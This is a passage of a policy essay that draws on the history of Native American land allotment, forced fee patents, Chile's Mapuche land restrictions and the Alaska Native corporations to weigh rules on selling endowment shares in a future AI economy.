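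In 1915 a federal appeals court had described a much more demanding standard, which Porter quotes. A competent owner needed enough knowledge and judgment to negotiate a sale of the land and then manage or invest the money without losing the benefit of it. Half an hour is enough to find out whether someone speaks English, but not to learn much about how they would handle a persistent buyer or a large sum of cash.

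Some commissioners reached cautious conclusions. At the Kiowa agency in Oklahoma, O.M. McPherson's commission interviewed 500 owners, and 12 signed applications. McPherson advised waiting nine or ten years before trying again. But Lane had already told him to submit the names of competent owners who had not applied, calling them "the very ones we should be sure to get". If an owner refused a patent, the superintendent sent it by registered mail and told the tax collector. The commission issued a patent to Rush Roberts, president of the Pawnee Tribal Council, even though he had explained through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want one.

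McMillen's *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* quotes two superintendents whose remarks expose a flaw in this policy. The one at Crow Creek in South Dakota argued in 1912 that asking for a patent was evidence of incompetence, because an owner could use trust land in the same way without paying tax. Morton Colgrove, on the Coeur d'Alene Reservation in Idaho, considered refusal a mark of competence but still recommended a patent for one woman "although she does not want it". If refusing a patent shows good judgment, then forcing patents on competent people removes protection from owners who sensibly chose to keep it.

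Better commissions would not have solved the whole problem, because superintendents accounted for 13,545 patents by the end of 1917 and the commissions for only 1,824. Superintendents often worked without supervision, and some worked with local land dealers.

### What happened to the released land

McMillen counts over 32,000 fee patents for the years 1906 to 1920, which together released 4.2 million acres. The Indian Office issued more than half of them after 1916, and it issued about 10,000 without the owners' consent. Nobody tracked all the recipients, so there is no reliable national rate of loss. Cato Sells, Commissioner of Indian Affairs under Lane, had pushed the policy hard. He wrote in 1920 that he knew only "in a general way" that a large percentage of recipients soon disposed of their land, often for too little.

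*Brief for Historical and Legal Scholars as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (Berger and Routel), a Supreme Court filing that opposed Nebraska's attempt to shrink the Omaha Reservation, describes how businessmen from the town of Pender formed a syndicate and arranged to buy plots there before the trust period ended. The evidence of fraud became so strong that the president extended the period by ten years. The government then sent the Omaha the first competency commission, in 1909 or 1910, to appease the angry speculators.

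This commission was supposed to choose people who knew English and could support themselves. One of its patents went to a Mrs. Blackbird, who was 65 and spoke no English. A merchant told her that a document would cancel her debt to him, but it was a deed that gave him her property, worth $10,000, for one dollar. By 1912, 90 percent of the people with patents had lost their land, and most of what remained was mortgaged. The Omaha had fertile land and faced organized buyers, so their losses were probably among the worst.

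In a fraud at the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, the superintendent and his clerk conspired with a land dealer to induce two dozen Otoes to apply for patents. The conspirators filled out the forms and vouched for the applicants' competence, so a land buyer was in effect helping to decide who was judged competent. They also charged the applicants for this service, leaving them in debt as well as at risk of losing their land.

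The government could rarely undo a release. Acts of 1927 and 1931 allowed some owners to return land to trust, but only if they had not sold or mortgaged it. The Indian Office canceled about 470 patents, fewer than 5 percent of the number it had forced on people. Porter's ruling concerned Clara Hudson, a Rosebud Sioux woman who received a patent in 1917 without applying for it, mortgaged the land within a year and sold it in 1919 for $12,500. Her family sued for its return more than 60 years later. Porter held that the patent was legal, and added that even a mistaken competency finding would not void it once innocent buyers had acquired the land. Wrongly refusing a patent was easier to correct, because officials could issue one the following year, and this difference favors releasing owners slowly.

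But some families did well after release. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) linked records of individual plots to households in the 1940 census. To separate the effect of full title from the qualities of the people who obtained it, the paper used the fact that some agents issued patents much more readily than others and that the government rotated agents among reservations. Families with full title were less likely than others on the same reservation to live on a farm or own their home, which suggests that many had sold. But they were more likely to work for wages, and they moved into better occupations. Their children got more schooling and later earned more.

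This evidence gives designers a reason to doubt that every sale is a mistake. It depends on the assumption that agents who issued patents freely did not also help families in other ways. The bigger problem with applying it to AI is that many of the measured gains came through work. A family that sold its land in 1918 could move to town and live on wages, but a family that sells its shares will not have that option if AI pushes wages below the cost of living.

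### Why owners sold

Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who received a forced patent, expected from the start to lose her land. She said in a 1928 statement that the patent had frightened her because she knew she would mortgage or sell the land, and did not know where her groceries would come from afterward. She had debts and a tax bill but no cash, and even land worth thousands of dollars may not provide cash when bills are due.

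Suppose an endowment pays $1,000 a year forever. An investor who wants a 5 percent return values it at $1,000 / 0.05, or $20,000. An owner who urgently needs money may be willing to take $1 today instead of $1.25 next year. At that 25 percent discount rate, the endowment is worth only $1,000 / 0.25, or $4,000, to the owner. At any price between $4,000 and $20,000, both the investor and the owner would prefer to make the sale.

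If several well-informed buyers compete, they will bid close to $20,000 however desperate the owner is. An owner who needs $4,000 could then sell a fifth of the endowment and keep $800 a year in income. The very low price requires another problem besides the owner's need, such as a single buyer, a syndicate like the one in Pender, or an owner who doesn't know what the asset is worth.

Poor information can produce the same gap even when owners aren't desperate. Suppose everyone in a fast-growing economy wants a 25 percent return, and an endowment will pay $1,000 next year and 20 percent more each year after that. The endowment is worth $1,000 / (0.25 − 0.20), or $20,000, but an owner who expects the payment to stay at $1,000 will value it at $4,000. Growth like that could not continue forever, but owners who judge shares in an AI economy by past dividends could make a similar mistake.

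The average prices of allotted land do not look like distress prices. In Dippel and Frye's figures for 1919, an acre rented for $1.73 a year and sold for $21.14, so a buyer paid about 12 years' rent for a return of about 8 percent. A typical 160-acre plot would have brought $277 a year in rent or $3,382 in a sale. But those sales covered only 58,000 acres, far less than the government was releasing each year, so they may leave out many of the private sales at the worst prices. Even a fair price does not protect an owner who has to spend the money. Someone who sells for the full $20,000 and spends $5,000 a year has neither capital nor income after about four years.

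Pressure from buyers added to these problems. In 1909 the Indian Office found that wherever land speculation was active, people had urged owners to apply for patents, and many owners had then lost much of their land's value to fraud. The Berger and Routel brief quotes agents who saw tax collectors, car dealers and equipment salesmen descend on new patent holders. Language was also an obstacle in some places. McDonnell reports McPherson's finding that fewer than a quarter of the adult allottees at the Kiowa agency spoke English, so most could not check a deed or loan agreement themselves.

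### Unwise choice or compulsion?

Forced patents probably do not account for most of the loss, since they were only about a third of the patents issued by 1920. The 60 percent failure rate came from 1907 and 1908, when the Indian Office was still acting mainly on applications. Compulsion by officials cannot explain those early losses, although speculators had prompted some of the applications.

The applicants' plans were often sensible. Most applications the office endorsed around 1912 covered only part of the owner's land, and in 90 percent of cases the owner wanted to sell some of it to improve the rest. This was reasonable because farming ran on credit and banks would not lend to people without title to their land (Bristow, 2025, *The Dawes Act*). A safe source of small loans might have prevented some of these sales. A stricter ban would also have prevented them, but it would have left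 owners without the money to improve their farms.

After 1916, it is harder to tell whether owners chose to take patents or were forced to. Some soldiers received patents while they were away fighting in the First World War and could not object. Other owners signed for their patents because officials or neighbors told them they would otherwise lose the land. Charles Burke, the congressman behind the 1906 Act, ran the Indian Office in the 1920s and treated acceptance of a patent as consent. He also treated taking out a mortgage as consent, even if the owner had done so to pay a tax that the government had no right to let the county collect. By the 1930s, some government lawyers regarded tax payments made under threat of a tax sale as compelled.

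The records don't show exactly how many sales each cause explains, but they suggest that foolishness was a minor one. Most sellers whose reasons we know were short of money, under pressure or badly informed, and often all three. A ban on sales stops the transfer in each case, but owners still need money for food and taxes. And if officials can lift the ban, buyers have a reason to pressure them.

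### Comparing the rules

The owner in the earlier example, who has $1,000 a year and urgently needs cash, would fare very differently under each of the main rules.

| Rule | What the owner can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | Sell the whole endowment, perhaps for $4,000 | One bad bargain can be permanent |
| Five-year lock-up | Wait, or promise now to sell later | Buyers make deals before it ends |
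| Release after a test | Sell after passing | Examiners make mistakes or hurry |
| Release only on request | Sell after asking | Buyers can prompt the request |
| Sale of up to five years' income | Raise $2,700 to $4,300 and later get the income back | Owners may sell again and again |
| Permanent ban on sale | Collect $1,000 a year | An emergency may go unmet |

A lock-up, a period during which nobody may sell, has the advantage that no one has to judge individual owners. It helps only if owners are better prepared when it ends. The Dawes Act's 25-year restriction on sales was meant to give allottees time to learn farming and business, but the government provided little of the training. With AI, owners could be at a greater disadvantage after a lock-up than before it, if the agents that trade with them improve faster than they learn.

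A lock-up can also make a bad bargain worse. Suppose the owner signs a contract today to hand over the endowment in five years and keeps the income until then. An owner with a discount rate of 25 percent would accept as little as $1,310 for this promise, while a buyer with a discount rate of 5 percent would value it at about $15,670. The buyer's valuation is 12 times the owner's, compared with 5 times in an immediate sale. The risk that a court will refuse to enforce the contract lowers what a buyer will pay, but some buyers will take the chance when the margin is this wide. Speculators on the Omaha Reservation made advance deals even though the Dawes Act declared such contracts void.

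Another drawback of tests is that they change how people behave. Leo Sampson, a government interpreter on the Umatilla Reservation in Oregon, told Lane that his neighbors had seen the commission's finding put his land in danger and had decided it was better to remain "incompetent". Elsewhere the effect may have been more useful. Dippel and Frye found that mothers and children on allotted reservations had about two more years of schooling than those of the same tribe on unallotted ones, and they think families were trying to impress the agents who issued patents. A test of general ability also measures the wrong thing, because an owner's safety depends on who is on the other side of the deal, and a person who passes at 30 may still be desperate at 45.

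Releasing land only when the owner asks would have prevented the 10,000 forced patents, and such a rule is very easy to include. But it offers little protection by itself, as the early applicants and the Otoe case show. It could be combined with a delay and a limit on the amount released. Under Payne, the department often released only half of an owner's land, such as 160 of 320 acres. An owner who made a mistake with the first half would still have had the second.

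Letting owners sell future income but not the principal also limits the damage. Five annual payments of $1,000 are worth about $4,330 at a 5 percent discount rate and $2,690 at 25 percent. A desperate owner can therefore raise nearly as much as by selling the entire endowment at the worst price, and will receive the full $1,000 a year again from the sixth year. The rule would need to limit repeated sales, since an owner who kept selling the next five years of income would never get the payments back.

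A permanent ban on sale protects owners best against buyers, but it lasts only as long as the law that imposes it. American courts treated an allottee's tax exemption as a property right, yet held that Congress could remove the ban on sale without the owner's consent.

### The objection from paternalism

Any of these restrictions can be criticized as paternalistic. An adult usually knows better than a legislator whether an operation or a new business is worth giving up some dividends. The power to sell also adds to the value of property. The Supreme Court observed in 1919 that land the owner cannot sell is worth only what it yields in use. Trust status also gave officials control over allottees' property, which they often exercised on racist assumptions. Francis Leupp, the Commissioner when the Burke Act passed, said that patents would free people from "the shackles of wardship".

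Many of the people Leupp's successors freed had asked to keep the restriction. Allen Patawa owned one of the best farms on the Umatilla Reservation, and the commission judged him competent. He told Lane that with a patent he "might take a notion to sell my allotment", and that he would then surely lose both the land and the money. More than 200 Nez Perce also did not want officials to declare them competent. A capable person can foresee a moment of weakness and want protection from it, as gamblers do when they ask a casino to bar them. Overriding that wish was paternalistic too. James McLaughlin, a commissioner, was disappointed that so many owners sold, but he consoled himself that they would now have to hustle for a living and would become stronger.

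This reply covers only people who want the restriction. For everyone else, the better argument is that a sale can burden other people, who must either support the seller or let them go without if wages cannot support them. A uniform rule attached to a public grant also avoids the judgment of individuals that a competency finding involves. Allottees had a stronger complaint than the recipients of such a grant would have, because the land already belonged to their tribes.

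The argument from costs to others justifies protecting enough capital to live on, and not much more. A reasonable rule would ban the sale of that basic holding, allow limited advances on its income for emergencies, and let people do as they like with anything above it. The protected amount would have to rise with the cost of living, since fast economic growth could push up land and energy prices.

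### Warning signs

The clearest sign of trouble is a contract to sell signed before a lock-up ends, while there is still time to intervene. In May 1916, Lane traveled to the Yankton Reservation in South Dakota to hand out patents at a ceremony where each new owner received a purse as a reminder to save. When he arrived, he found that many of the intended recipients had already agreed to sell. After hours of inquiry, he withdrew 25 names and gave patents to about 200 other people. For shares, the equivalent would be a loan due the day the lock-up ends, or a document letting a buyer act for the owner from that day.

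Regulators should also look at who prepares the applications. If the same dealer fills out dozens of forms or pays the applicants' fees, the requests may be the dealer's idea. An approval rate as high as the 98 percent of 1907 and 1908 suggests that nobody is really examining the cases. The Indian Office discovered its 60 percent failure rate only because it checked afterward, so an agency that releases owners should check on them a year or two later and publish the results. Regulators should be especially suspicious when buyers complain about an obstructive official. When the federal agent on the Omaha Reservation tried to stop the Pender syndicate's advance purchases, the syndicate's members had him removed from office.

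## Weighing the costs of a permanent sale ban and the case for common ownership

The Pender syndicate depended on officials who had the power to release land. Congress took most of that power away in 1934, when the Indian Reorganization Act froze the remaining allotments in trust. After that, an owner needed special approval from the Secretary of the Interior to take land out of trust. Many reservations have been checkerboards of full-title and trust plots ever since.

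Economists treat the checkerboard as a natural experiment because similar plots ended up under different conditions, much as if a researcher had assigned them. They have used it to make a fairly good estimate of how much the ban reduces production. They know much less about whether the protection is worth the lost production.

### Neighboring plots under different titles

In the latest version of their study, Dippel and colleagues found that plots with full title are 13 percent more likely to be developed than trust plots and have 35 percent more land in cultivation. Land counts as developed if it has anything built on it, such as a house, a factory or a paved road. The sample covers about 91,000 parcels and 9.5 million acres, according to a summary by the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

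In a 2020 draft, Dippel and colleagues worked out from federal deed records which allotments had left trust by 1934, and placed each one on the government's survey grid of 160-acre squares. They then used satellite images for 1974, 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 to measure how people used each square.

In 1974, crops covered 27 percent of the full-title land but only 10 percent of the trust land. Comparing the two groups directly is misleading because much of the full-title land lies in places with better soil. Dippel and colleagues therefore compared plots only with others in the same two-mile-by-two-mile square, which contains 16 plots. Within these squares, the measured differences in soil, elevation and ruggedness disappeared. The gap in cultivation shrank from 17 percentage points to less than 4, so location explained nearly four-fifths of the original gap.

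The people might still have differed. If officials released land mainly to the keenest farmers, those families might farm more today under any title. Comparing plots whose original owners had the same surname on the same reservation reduced the estimated effect only slightly. Dippel and colleagues also used a test based on the allottees' birth years. On a typical reservation, officials gave land to nearly everyone alive in one large wave. Children born afterward received their plots years later, so those plots had less time to leave trust before 1934. Each year of delay lowered a plot's chance of release by 1.8 percentage points, so a plot issued ten years after the main wave was about 18 points less likely to end up with full title. Because birth year has nothing to do with farming skill, the title is a likely reason if people now use the late plots less than the early ones next door.

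This test gave an effect roughly twice as large as the comparison of neighbors. The estimate was similar when Dippel and colleagues also used the rotation of federal agents, which Dippel and Frye had used to study households. The birth-year test assumes that an allottee's age affects land use today only through the title, which is not quite true. Older allottees died earlier, so their trust plots have had longer to split among heirs, which would make the estimate too low. The late plots were also on slightly worse land, which would make it too high, although Dippel and colleagues adjusted for land quality.

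The 2020 draft reported that trust plots had 4 percentage points less land in cultivation. This figure probably differs from the 35 percent mostly because it is in percentage points. By 2012, crops covered about 11 percent of trust land, and 4 is roughly 35 percent of 11. On a 160-acre plot, that means about 18 acres of crops under trust instead of 24. The later sample is also larger, so the two figures need not match exactly.

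The draft's estimate in dollars deserves more suspicion. It put the gain from full title at $973 to $4,765 an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot. Trust land has no market price, so Dippel and colleagues multiplied the effect on land use by the relation between land use and assessed values near reservations in Montana, Washington and Utah. The gain is only about 1 to 9 percent, but it is large in dollars because the median property in those areas was assessed at between $25,000 and $183,000 an acre, which is more like the price of a house lot than of farmland. On Montana pasture worth around $1,000 an acre, a 9 percent gain would be $90 an acre. The estimate also leaves out what owners would have to spend on buildings or plowing to achieve the gain.

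How the gap changed over time matters more for an AI-era endowment than its size in any one year. Most of the gap in cultivation already existed in 1974. There was no gap in development that year, but one opened and widened in every later decade, as reservation economies moved from farming into manufacturing, tourism and other services. Owners of trust land could keep using it as before, but found it harder to put it to new uses. The harm from a sale ban may therefore seem small in a stable economy but grow large when the economy changes rapidly.

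### Collateral, farm size and heirs

Owners still cannot use trust land as collateral for a loan, and buildings on it don't work as collateral either, because they can't be moved. Dippel and colleagues note that Native Americans have by far the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the country, since a lender can tow a mobile home away. The number of lenders specializing in Native American customers on reservations rose from 12 to 45 between 1974 and 2012. Where they opened, development increased much more on full-title plots than on trust plots. Ordinary banks near reservations had a similar but much weaker effect.

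The sale ban also makes it hard to merge plots into larger farms. Almost all the plots in the study are in areas where the average farm is larger than 160 acres. Dippel and colleagues found that 31 percent of all plots belonged to a block of crops that crossed plot boundaries, and that full-title plots were about 5 percentage points more likely to belong to one. The difference was clear only where farms averaged more than about 1,600 acres. Apparently, a farmer can rent two or three neighboring trust plots without much difficulty, but renting a dozen is harder.

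Fractionation, the splitting of one plot among ever more heirs, can make it difficult to rent out even a single plot. Each heir gets an undivided share, a percentage of the whole plot rather than a separate piece of it. Heirs with full title can sell the land and divide the money, or one of them can take out a mortgage and buy out the others, but heirs to trust land could do neither. The government did not let allottees write wills until 1913, and few did so for some time afterward.

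Suppose a 160-acre plot rents for $3,200 a year. Each owner leaves equal shares to four children, every owner must sign the yearly lease, and finding each owner and getting a signature costs $40.

| Generation | Owners | Share of the rent, each | Cost of all signatures | Received after costs, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allottee | 1 | $3,200 | $40 | $3,160 |
| Children | 4 | $800 | $160 | $760 |
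| Grandchildren | 16 | $200 | $640 | $160 |
| Great-grandchildren | 64 | $50 | $2,560 | $10 |

In the next generation there would be 256 owners, and collecting their signatures would cost more than three times the rent. The land would probably lie idle.

Larger families explain only part of this decline. If allottees and their descendants all married people whose families had also received plots, each great-grandchild would inherit shares in eight allottees' plots, equivalent to 20 acres and worth $400 a year. But each plot would have 64 owners, and collecting all their signatures would reduce the $400 to $80.

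Real cases can be worse. The average trust plot has 13 owners, but a 1987 report described a 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse Reservation with 439 owners. The largest owner received $82.85 a year, and a third of the owners received less than five cents. The government has since set aside $1.9 billion under a legal settlement over trust land to buy such interests and return them to tribal control.

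Dippel and colleagues could measure the effect of fractionation on farming only roughly, because ownership records are confidential. They assumed that an allottee missing from the census rolls of the mid-1930s had already died, and that ownership of the plot had therefore begun to split early. Trust plots with a missing allottee had about 0.6 percentage points less land in crops than other trust plots, while full-title plots showed no clear difference. The effect is modest, though such a crude measure probably misses some of it. Oil is a more dramatic example. Parker and Leonard, in *Private Versus Government Ownership of Natural Resources*, studied the drilling boom of 2005 to 2015 on the Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota. Private ownership led to more oil production than government ownership on parcels larger than 5 acres if they had one owner, but only on those larger than 63 acres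 if they had several.

Fractionation can also happen without a sale ban. According to a VoxEU column, about half of Black-owned land in the rural South is heirs' property, which relatives own jointly, usually because someone died without a will. No federal trust stops those families from selling, so the rules of inheritance and co-ownership can do similar damage by themselves. A legislature could change those rules without lifting a sale ban.

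### Production and ownership

None of these estimates shows whether Native families kept their land. Satellite images can show that wheat grows on a plot, but not who owns it. If a family sold its full-title plot cheaply in 1920 and the buyer's descendants grow wheat there today, the wheat counts in favor of full title. That is reasonable in a study of production, but it would be perverse for someone designing an endowment to count the plot as a success.

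The Mapuche, Chile's largest Indigenous group, held their reservations in common until the state divided the land into individual plots. *Who Gains from Individual Property Rights* (2024) reports that the division improved land use and economic conditions within the former reservations. But the descendants of the original residents did not share in the gains, because the sale of plots had exposed them to dispossession.

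A later Chilean law suggests that a partial ban can protect ownership at fairly low cost. Since 1993, Mapuche owners within the old reservation boundaries have been able to sell to one another, but not to outsiders. They also may not mortgage the land or lease it to outsiders for more than five years. In *The impacts of restrictions to individual rights on Indigenous lands*, Jordán, Jaimovich and Heilmayr (2025) used property records to measure ownership around the city of Temuco. The average Mapuche share of a protected property fell only from about 92 to 90 percent after 1993. By comparing these properties with similar ones outside the boundaries, they estimated that the loss would have been about three times as large without the law.

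The law worked much better where a public registry listed the property. In the five years after an owner's death, Mapuche ownership fell by more than 25 percentage points on unregistered properties and by about 3 on registered ones. Yet about 80 percent of registered properties dropped off the registry when heirs took over. Some of the protection therefore disappeared because nobody updated the registry, a problem that an endowment with electronic accounts could easily avoid.

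To test whether the ban affects land use, Jordán and colleagues compared registered and unregistered plots belonging to the same person and found no significant difference. They could rule out a loss of more than 1.1 percentage points in crops and buildings combined, but those uses cover only 1.7 percent of the land, so the study could have missed a loss of half of them. The evidence is stronger for grassland, which covers 85 percent of the area and was just as productive on registered plots. Even among the region's non-Mapuche farmers, who can mortgage their land, only about 6 percent had recently used private credit. A ban on mortgages would do more harm where people rely on loans.

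The Chilean law limits who can buy but still allows sales. A country could similarly let citizens sell endowment shares only to other citizens, which would keep out foreign investors and independent AI agents. But this would not stop a few rich citizens from buying most of the shares unless the law also limited how many one person could hold.

### What would carry over to shares

Most of the production lost on trust land would not be lost with units in a fund. An allottee had to raise money before the land could produce more, whereas the companies in a fund decide what to build and borrow the money themselves. Fund units also don't need to be merged the way neighboring plots did, because the fund has already pooled the assets.

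Fund units also don't need 64 signatures. If the allottee in the example had left 160 units instead of 160 acres, each great-grandchild would have received 2.5 of them. With units from all eight great-grandparents, each great-grandchild would have 20 in a single account and collect the full $400. Income per person would still fall from $3,200 to $400, because there would be eight times as many descendants as original owners. Damaging fractionation would return only if people received something indivisible, such as a house, a small private company or a rack of computers.

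The lack of collateral does apply here too, though it affects the owner's other plans more than the endowment. Someone who cannot pledge their shares may be unable to borrow for a business, a home or medical treatment. The limited advances on income discussed earlier would help with small needs but not finance a large project.

An owner who may not sell shares can also be stuck with a failing company, a danger the land studies barely address. Suppose two people each start with $20,000. One owns shares in a single company that grow at 5 percent a year, and the other owns a fund that keeps up with an economy growing at 25 percent a year. After ten years, the first has about $33,000 and the second about $186,000. The law should therefore restrict withdrawals from the account but allow exchanges within it. Those exchanges also need limits, because if owners could swap a broad fund for any asset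 at any price, a seller could take the fund in return for worthless shares, even though the owner never withdrew any money.

### Reasons for making property inalienable

Economists usually presume that owners should be free to sell, since a voluntary sale moves property to someone who values it more. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the main exception, an inalienable right, which the law forbids transferring even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) extended the idea to a range of restrictions, which might forbid sales but allow gifts, or limit who may own a thing and how they may use it. She thought such restrictions could be justified where markets fail, where the state wants a benefit to reach particular people, or where a sale would undermine democratic government.

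The argument about reaching particular people seems to fit an endowment best, but it is weaker than it looks because an owner who sells at a fair price still has the benefit in cash. Justifying a ban on these grounds requires showing that prices will often be unfair, that sellers will soon have nothing left, or that it matters for people to own capital and not just to have had its value. The democratic argument depends on the voting rights attached to the shares. Nearly every democracy forbids people to sell their votes in elections, because a rich buyer could buy control of the government. Selling endowment shares would raise a similar problem if they carried enough votes to control the main AI companies, but not if they carried no votes.

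Margaret Jane Radin, another legal scholar, argued that some things are so closely tied to who people are that buying and selling them does harm. This is a serious reason to protect a tribe's homeland from sale, but it hardly applies to units in an index fund.

Coordination problems are a market failure that can hurt even owners who are neither desperate nor badly informed. Suppose 100 people each own one share in a company, and a share is worth $100 as long as the group controls the company. A buyer offers $60 a share, and everyone expects the remaining shares to be worth only $40 once the buyer has a majority. An owner who expects the others to keep their shares does best to keep theirs too, but one who expects the others to sell would rather take $60 than be left with $40. A rumor could be enough to make all 100 people sell their $100 shares for $60. The danger disappears if nobody may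 sell until a majority has voted to allow it, because in that vote each owner compares $60 with $100. This is an argument for letting the group decide about sales, which is easiest if it owns the property in common.

### Land that stayed with the tribes

The satellite study offers some evidence on common ownership, because large areas of the reservations were never allotted to individuals. In the 2020 draft, people used tribal land slightly more than nearby trust allotments. The difference was only about 15 percent of the gap between trust and full-title plots and could have arisen by chance. Tribal land fell behind the trust allotments in cultivation but did much better in development. Between 1974 and 2012, the developed share of the land rose by roughly 0.3 percentage points on trust allotments, 0.6 on tribal land and 0.7 on full-title plots.

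Dippel and colleagues do not claim that tribal ownership caused these differences, since the land that officials allotted was somewhat better to begin with. But the pattern casts doubt on the idea that the sale ban alone holds trust allotments back, because tribes cannot freely sell their trust land either. Unlike 64 cousins sharing an allotment, a tribe has a government that can choose a site for a factory or a hotel and sign the contract.

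That advantage was mostly nominal at first. The 1934 Act encouraged tribes to form their own governments, but the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the successor to the Indian Office, kept much of the control. One tribal member recalled that in the 1950s the bureau collected the rents and handled every lease and business deal. Tribes gained real independence from the bureau only around the 1970s, and the growth in development on their land followed. Common ownership seems to have helped once the owners could also make decisions about the land.

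Dippel and colleagues think either full title or a return to tribal control would be better than keeping allotments in individual trust. They expect full title to raise production most and tribal control to protect the tribes' territory better, and they would leave the choice to each tribe. According to the Wisconsin summary, Frye prefers more gradual remedies over privatizing everything. Examples include lenders that work with tribal communities, or a system like the one Mexico introduced in the 1990s, which at first let farmers sell land only within their community.

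### The Alaska Native corporations

Congress tried a mixture of common and individual ownership in Alaska. Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, Alaska Natives gave up their claims to most of the state in return for about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion. Business corporations received the land and money on their behalf. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by the federal audit office, describes 12 regional corporations with land, about 200 village corporations, and a thirteenth regional corporation for people living outside Alaska. Each eligible person got up to 100 shares in a regional corporation, and villagers also got shares in a village corporation. The cash came to about $12,400 per shareholder.

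Like the Dawes Act, the law relied on a waiting period, banning the sale of shares for 20 years. As the ban's end in 1991 approached, Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy up the corporations and their land, and they persuaded Congress to amend the settlement through *Public Law 100-241* (1988). Under the U.S. Code's *43 U.S.C. § 1629c Duration of Alienability Restrictions*, the ban now continues until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. *ANCSA at 35 Delivering on the Promise* (2007) compares this change to the Indian Reorganization Act, but without a federal trustee.

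The protection is unusually thorough. According to *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations*, shareholders cannot pledge their shares or promise them to a future buyer, and creditors cannot seize them, even in bankruptcy. Under U.S. Congress' *P.L. 92–203* (1971), as amended, an heir who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one receives no voting rights with the shares.

A document in the Reagan Library objected that the new default would break a promise in the 1971 law, which was that shareholders could sell for fair value after 20 years. Under the bill, it argued, they would lose that chance unless they won a vote under complex and burdensome procedures. The complaint is reasonable because a person who wanted to sell now needed the consent of others. Congress partly answered it with a provision in the U.S. Code that lets some shareholders who lose a vote on the restrictions demand payment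 for their shares. Such payments are fairer to people who want to leave, but they can drain money from a corporation whose wealth is mostly in land.

The ban kept the shares in Native hands, but the corporations lost much of the money behind them. *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"* (Colt, 2001) calculated that the 12 regional corporations together lost 80 percent of their original cash endowment in direct business operations between 1973 and 1993. The smaller corporations struggled too. In a survey reported in GAO's *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983), 63 regional and village corporations had made a profit in the previous fiscal year and 44 had made a loss.

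Colt tested and rejected the explanation that the corporations gave up profits to provide jobs for their shareholders. Those jobs brought substantial benefits at only three of the corporations, and the others lost money without that compensation. The sale ban may have contributed to the losses, though Colt did not test this. Shareholders in an ordinary company can sell when managers do badly, and others can see the price fall. Shareholders in the Alaska corporations could only vote, and they may have lacked the information to vote well. The corporations are exempt from most federal securities regulation. They must still send shareholders "substantially all the information" that other large companies report, but GAO found that nobody had defined the phrase and no federal agency checked compliance.

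The results were also very unequal. *Financial Performance of Alaska Native Regional Corporations* (Colt 1991) attributed much of the difference to luck with natural resources. The cash was divided fairly evenly, but the Ahtna region was due more than 1,600 acres per shareholder and the Sealaska region only 37. Acreage is a poor guide to value, however. Congress had foreseen some of this inequality and required each regional corporation to share 70 percent of its timber and mineral revenue among all 12 corporations in proportion to their original enrollment.

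The sharing rule narrows the gap but does not close it. Suppose a corporation with 4,828 shareholders, the number in the NANA region, receives $100 million from a mine. The 70 percent that it shares comes to about $940 for each of the 74,000 shareholders in the 12 regions. The 30 percent that it keeps adds $6,200 for each of its own shareholders. The thirteenth corporation had no land and no part in the sharing. It also had to pay out at least half of its settlement money to its shareholders, and it has been insolvent since 2007.

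The other corporations later recovered. ANCSA Regional Association's *2017 ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019) gives an average profit of $215.6 million a year over five years, on revenue of $8.6 billion. The corporations paid out more than their net income in dividends, scholarships and donations, and their combined equity grew by only 5.7 percent in five years, to $4 billion. The association acknowledges that such generous payments limit growth. The payments may be right for shareholders who need money now, but an endowment run this way would fall far behind a fast-growing economy.

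A pooled fund would share some of these weaknesses. One incompetent board can lose everyone's property at once, which thousands of separate owners would be unlikely to do, and a ban on selling shares does not prevent this. But the Alaska corporations were mostly operating businesses, concentrated in one state and run by people who had little chance to gain experience first. A national endowment could hold a small part of thousands of companies and run none of them. Its shareholders could still lose heavily in a general crash, but not because their managers had bought a failing business such as a cannery.

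### People born after the grant

The 1971 settlement gave shares only to people who were alive on December 18 of that year, so by the end of 2012 nobody aged 40 or under had received shares in the original distribution. People born after the 1971 cutoff had to inherit shares, receive them as a gift or wait for their corporation to issue new ones. Chugach Alaska Corporation's *ANCSA* explains that the amendments let corporations offer shares to descendants, elders and people whom the first enrollment had missed. By 2012, the shareholders of only 5 of the 13 regional corporations had voted to admit people born after the cutoff.

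The reluctance is understandable, because new shareholders reduce the payments to existing ones. If a corporation with 5,000 equal shareholders pays out $5 million a year, each receives $1,000. Admitting 5,000 children and grandchildren cuts the payment to $500. A parent whose children join may find that the family gains overall, but a shareholder without children loses half. The children and grandchildren would gain the most, but they can't vote because they are not yet shareholders.

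A permanent ban on sales makes this problem worse, since people born too late for a share cannot buy one either. The founders of an endowment could prevent this by setting a rule at the start that gives every newborn an equal share that ends at death, so that the number of shares always matches the number of people. Alaska's Permanent Fund similarly pays its dividend to each year's eligible residents. Parents in such an endowment could not leave their shares to their children, but the children would not need them because they would already have their own. Payments per person would still fall if the population grew faster than the fund.

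## Protecting the holding from taxes, debts, leases and inheritance losses

An owner can lose an endowment without agreeing to sell it. Unpaid taxes or debts can lead to its seizure, a long lease can give a tenant most of its value, and one heir who needs cash can force the others to sell. Allottees lost land in each of these ways. In many cases the land was still legally in trust, so the people who took it had no right to it.

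### From a tax bill to a tax sale

A fee patent made an allotment taxable even if it earned no cash. A family that grazed its own horses there, or grew its own food, might have no money to pay the tax. McMillen, drawing partly on affidavits that Kiowa owners signed in the late 1920s, traces how the first tax bill led to a mortgage, then default, then the loss of the land. Owners who had borrowed to pay one year's tax fell behind because the next year's tax came due on top of the loan payments. At the Kiowa agency, overdue taxes carried interest of 18 percent a year, so an unpaid bill doubled in a little over four years.

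Very small sums could start this process. A Blackfeet woman in Montana took out a $70 mortgage to pay her taxes. Other owners had no warning. One Citizen Potawatomi man discovered in 1926 that he had lost his land in a tax sale. Nobody had told him about the taxes, or about the fee patent that had made the land taxable almost ten years earlier.

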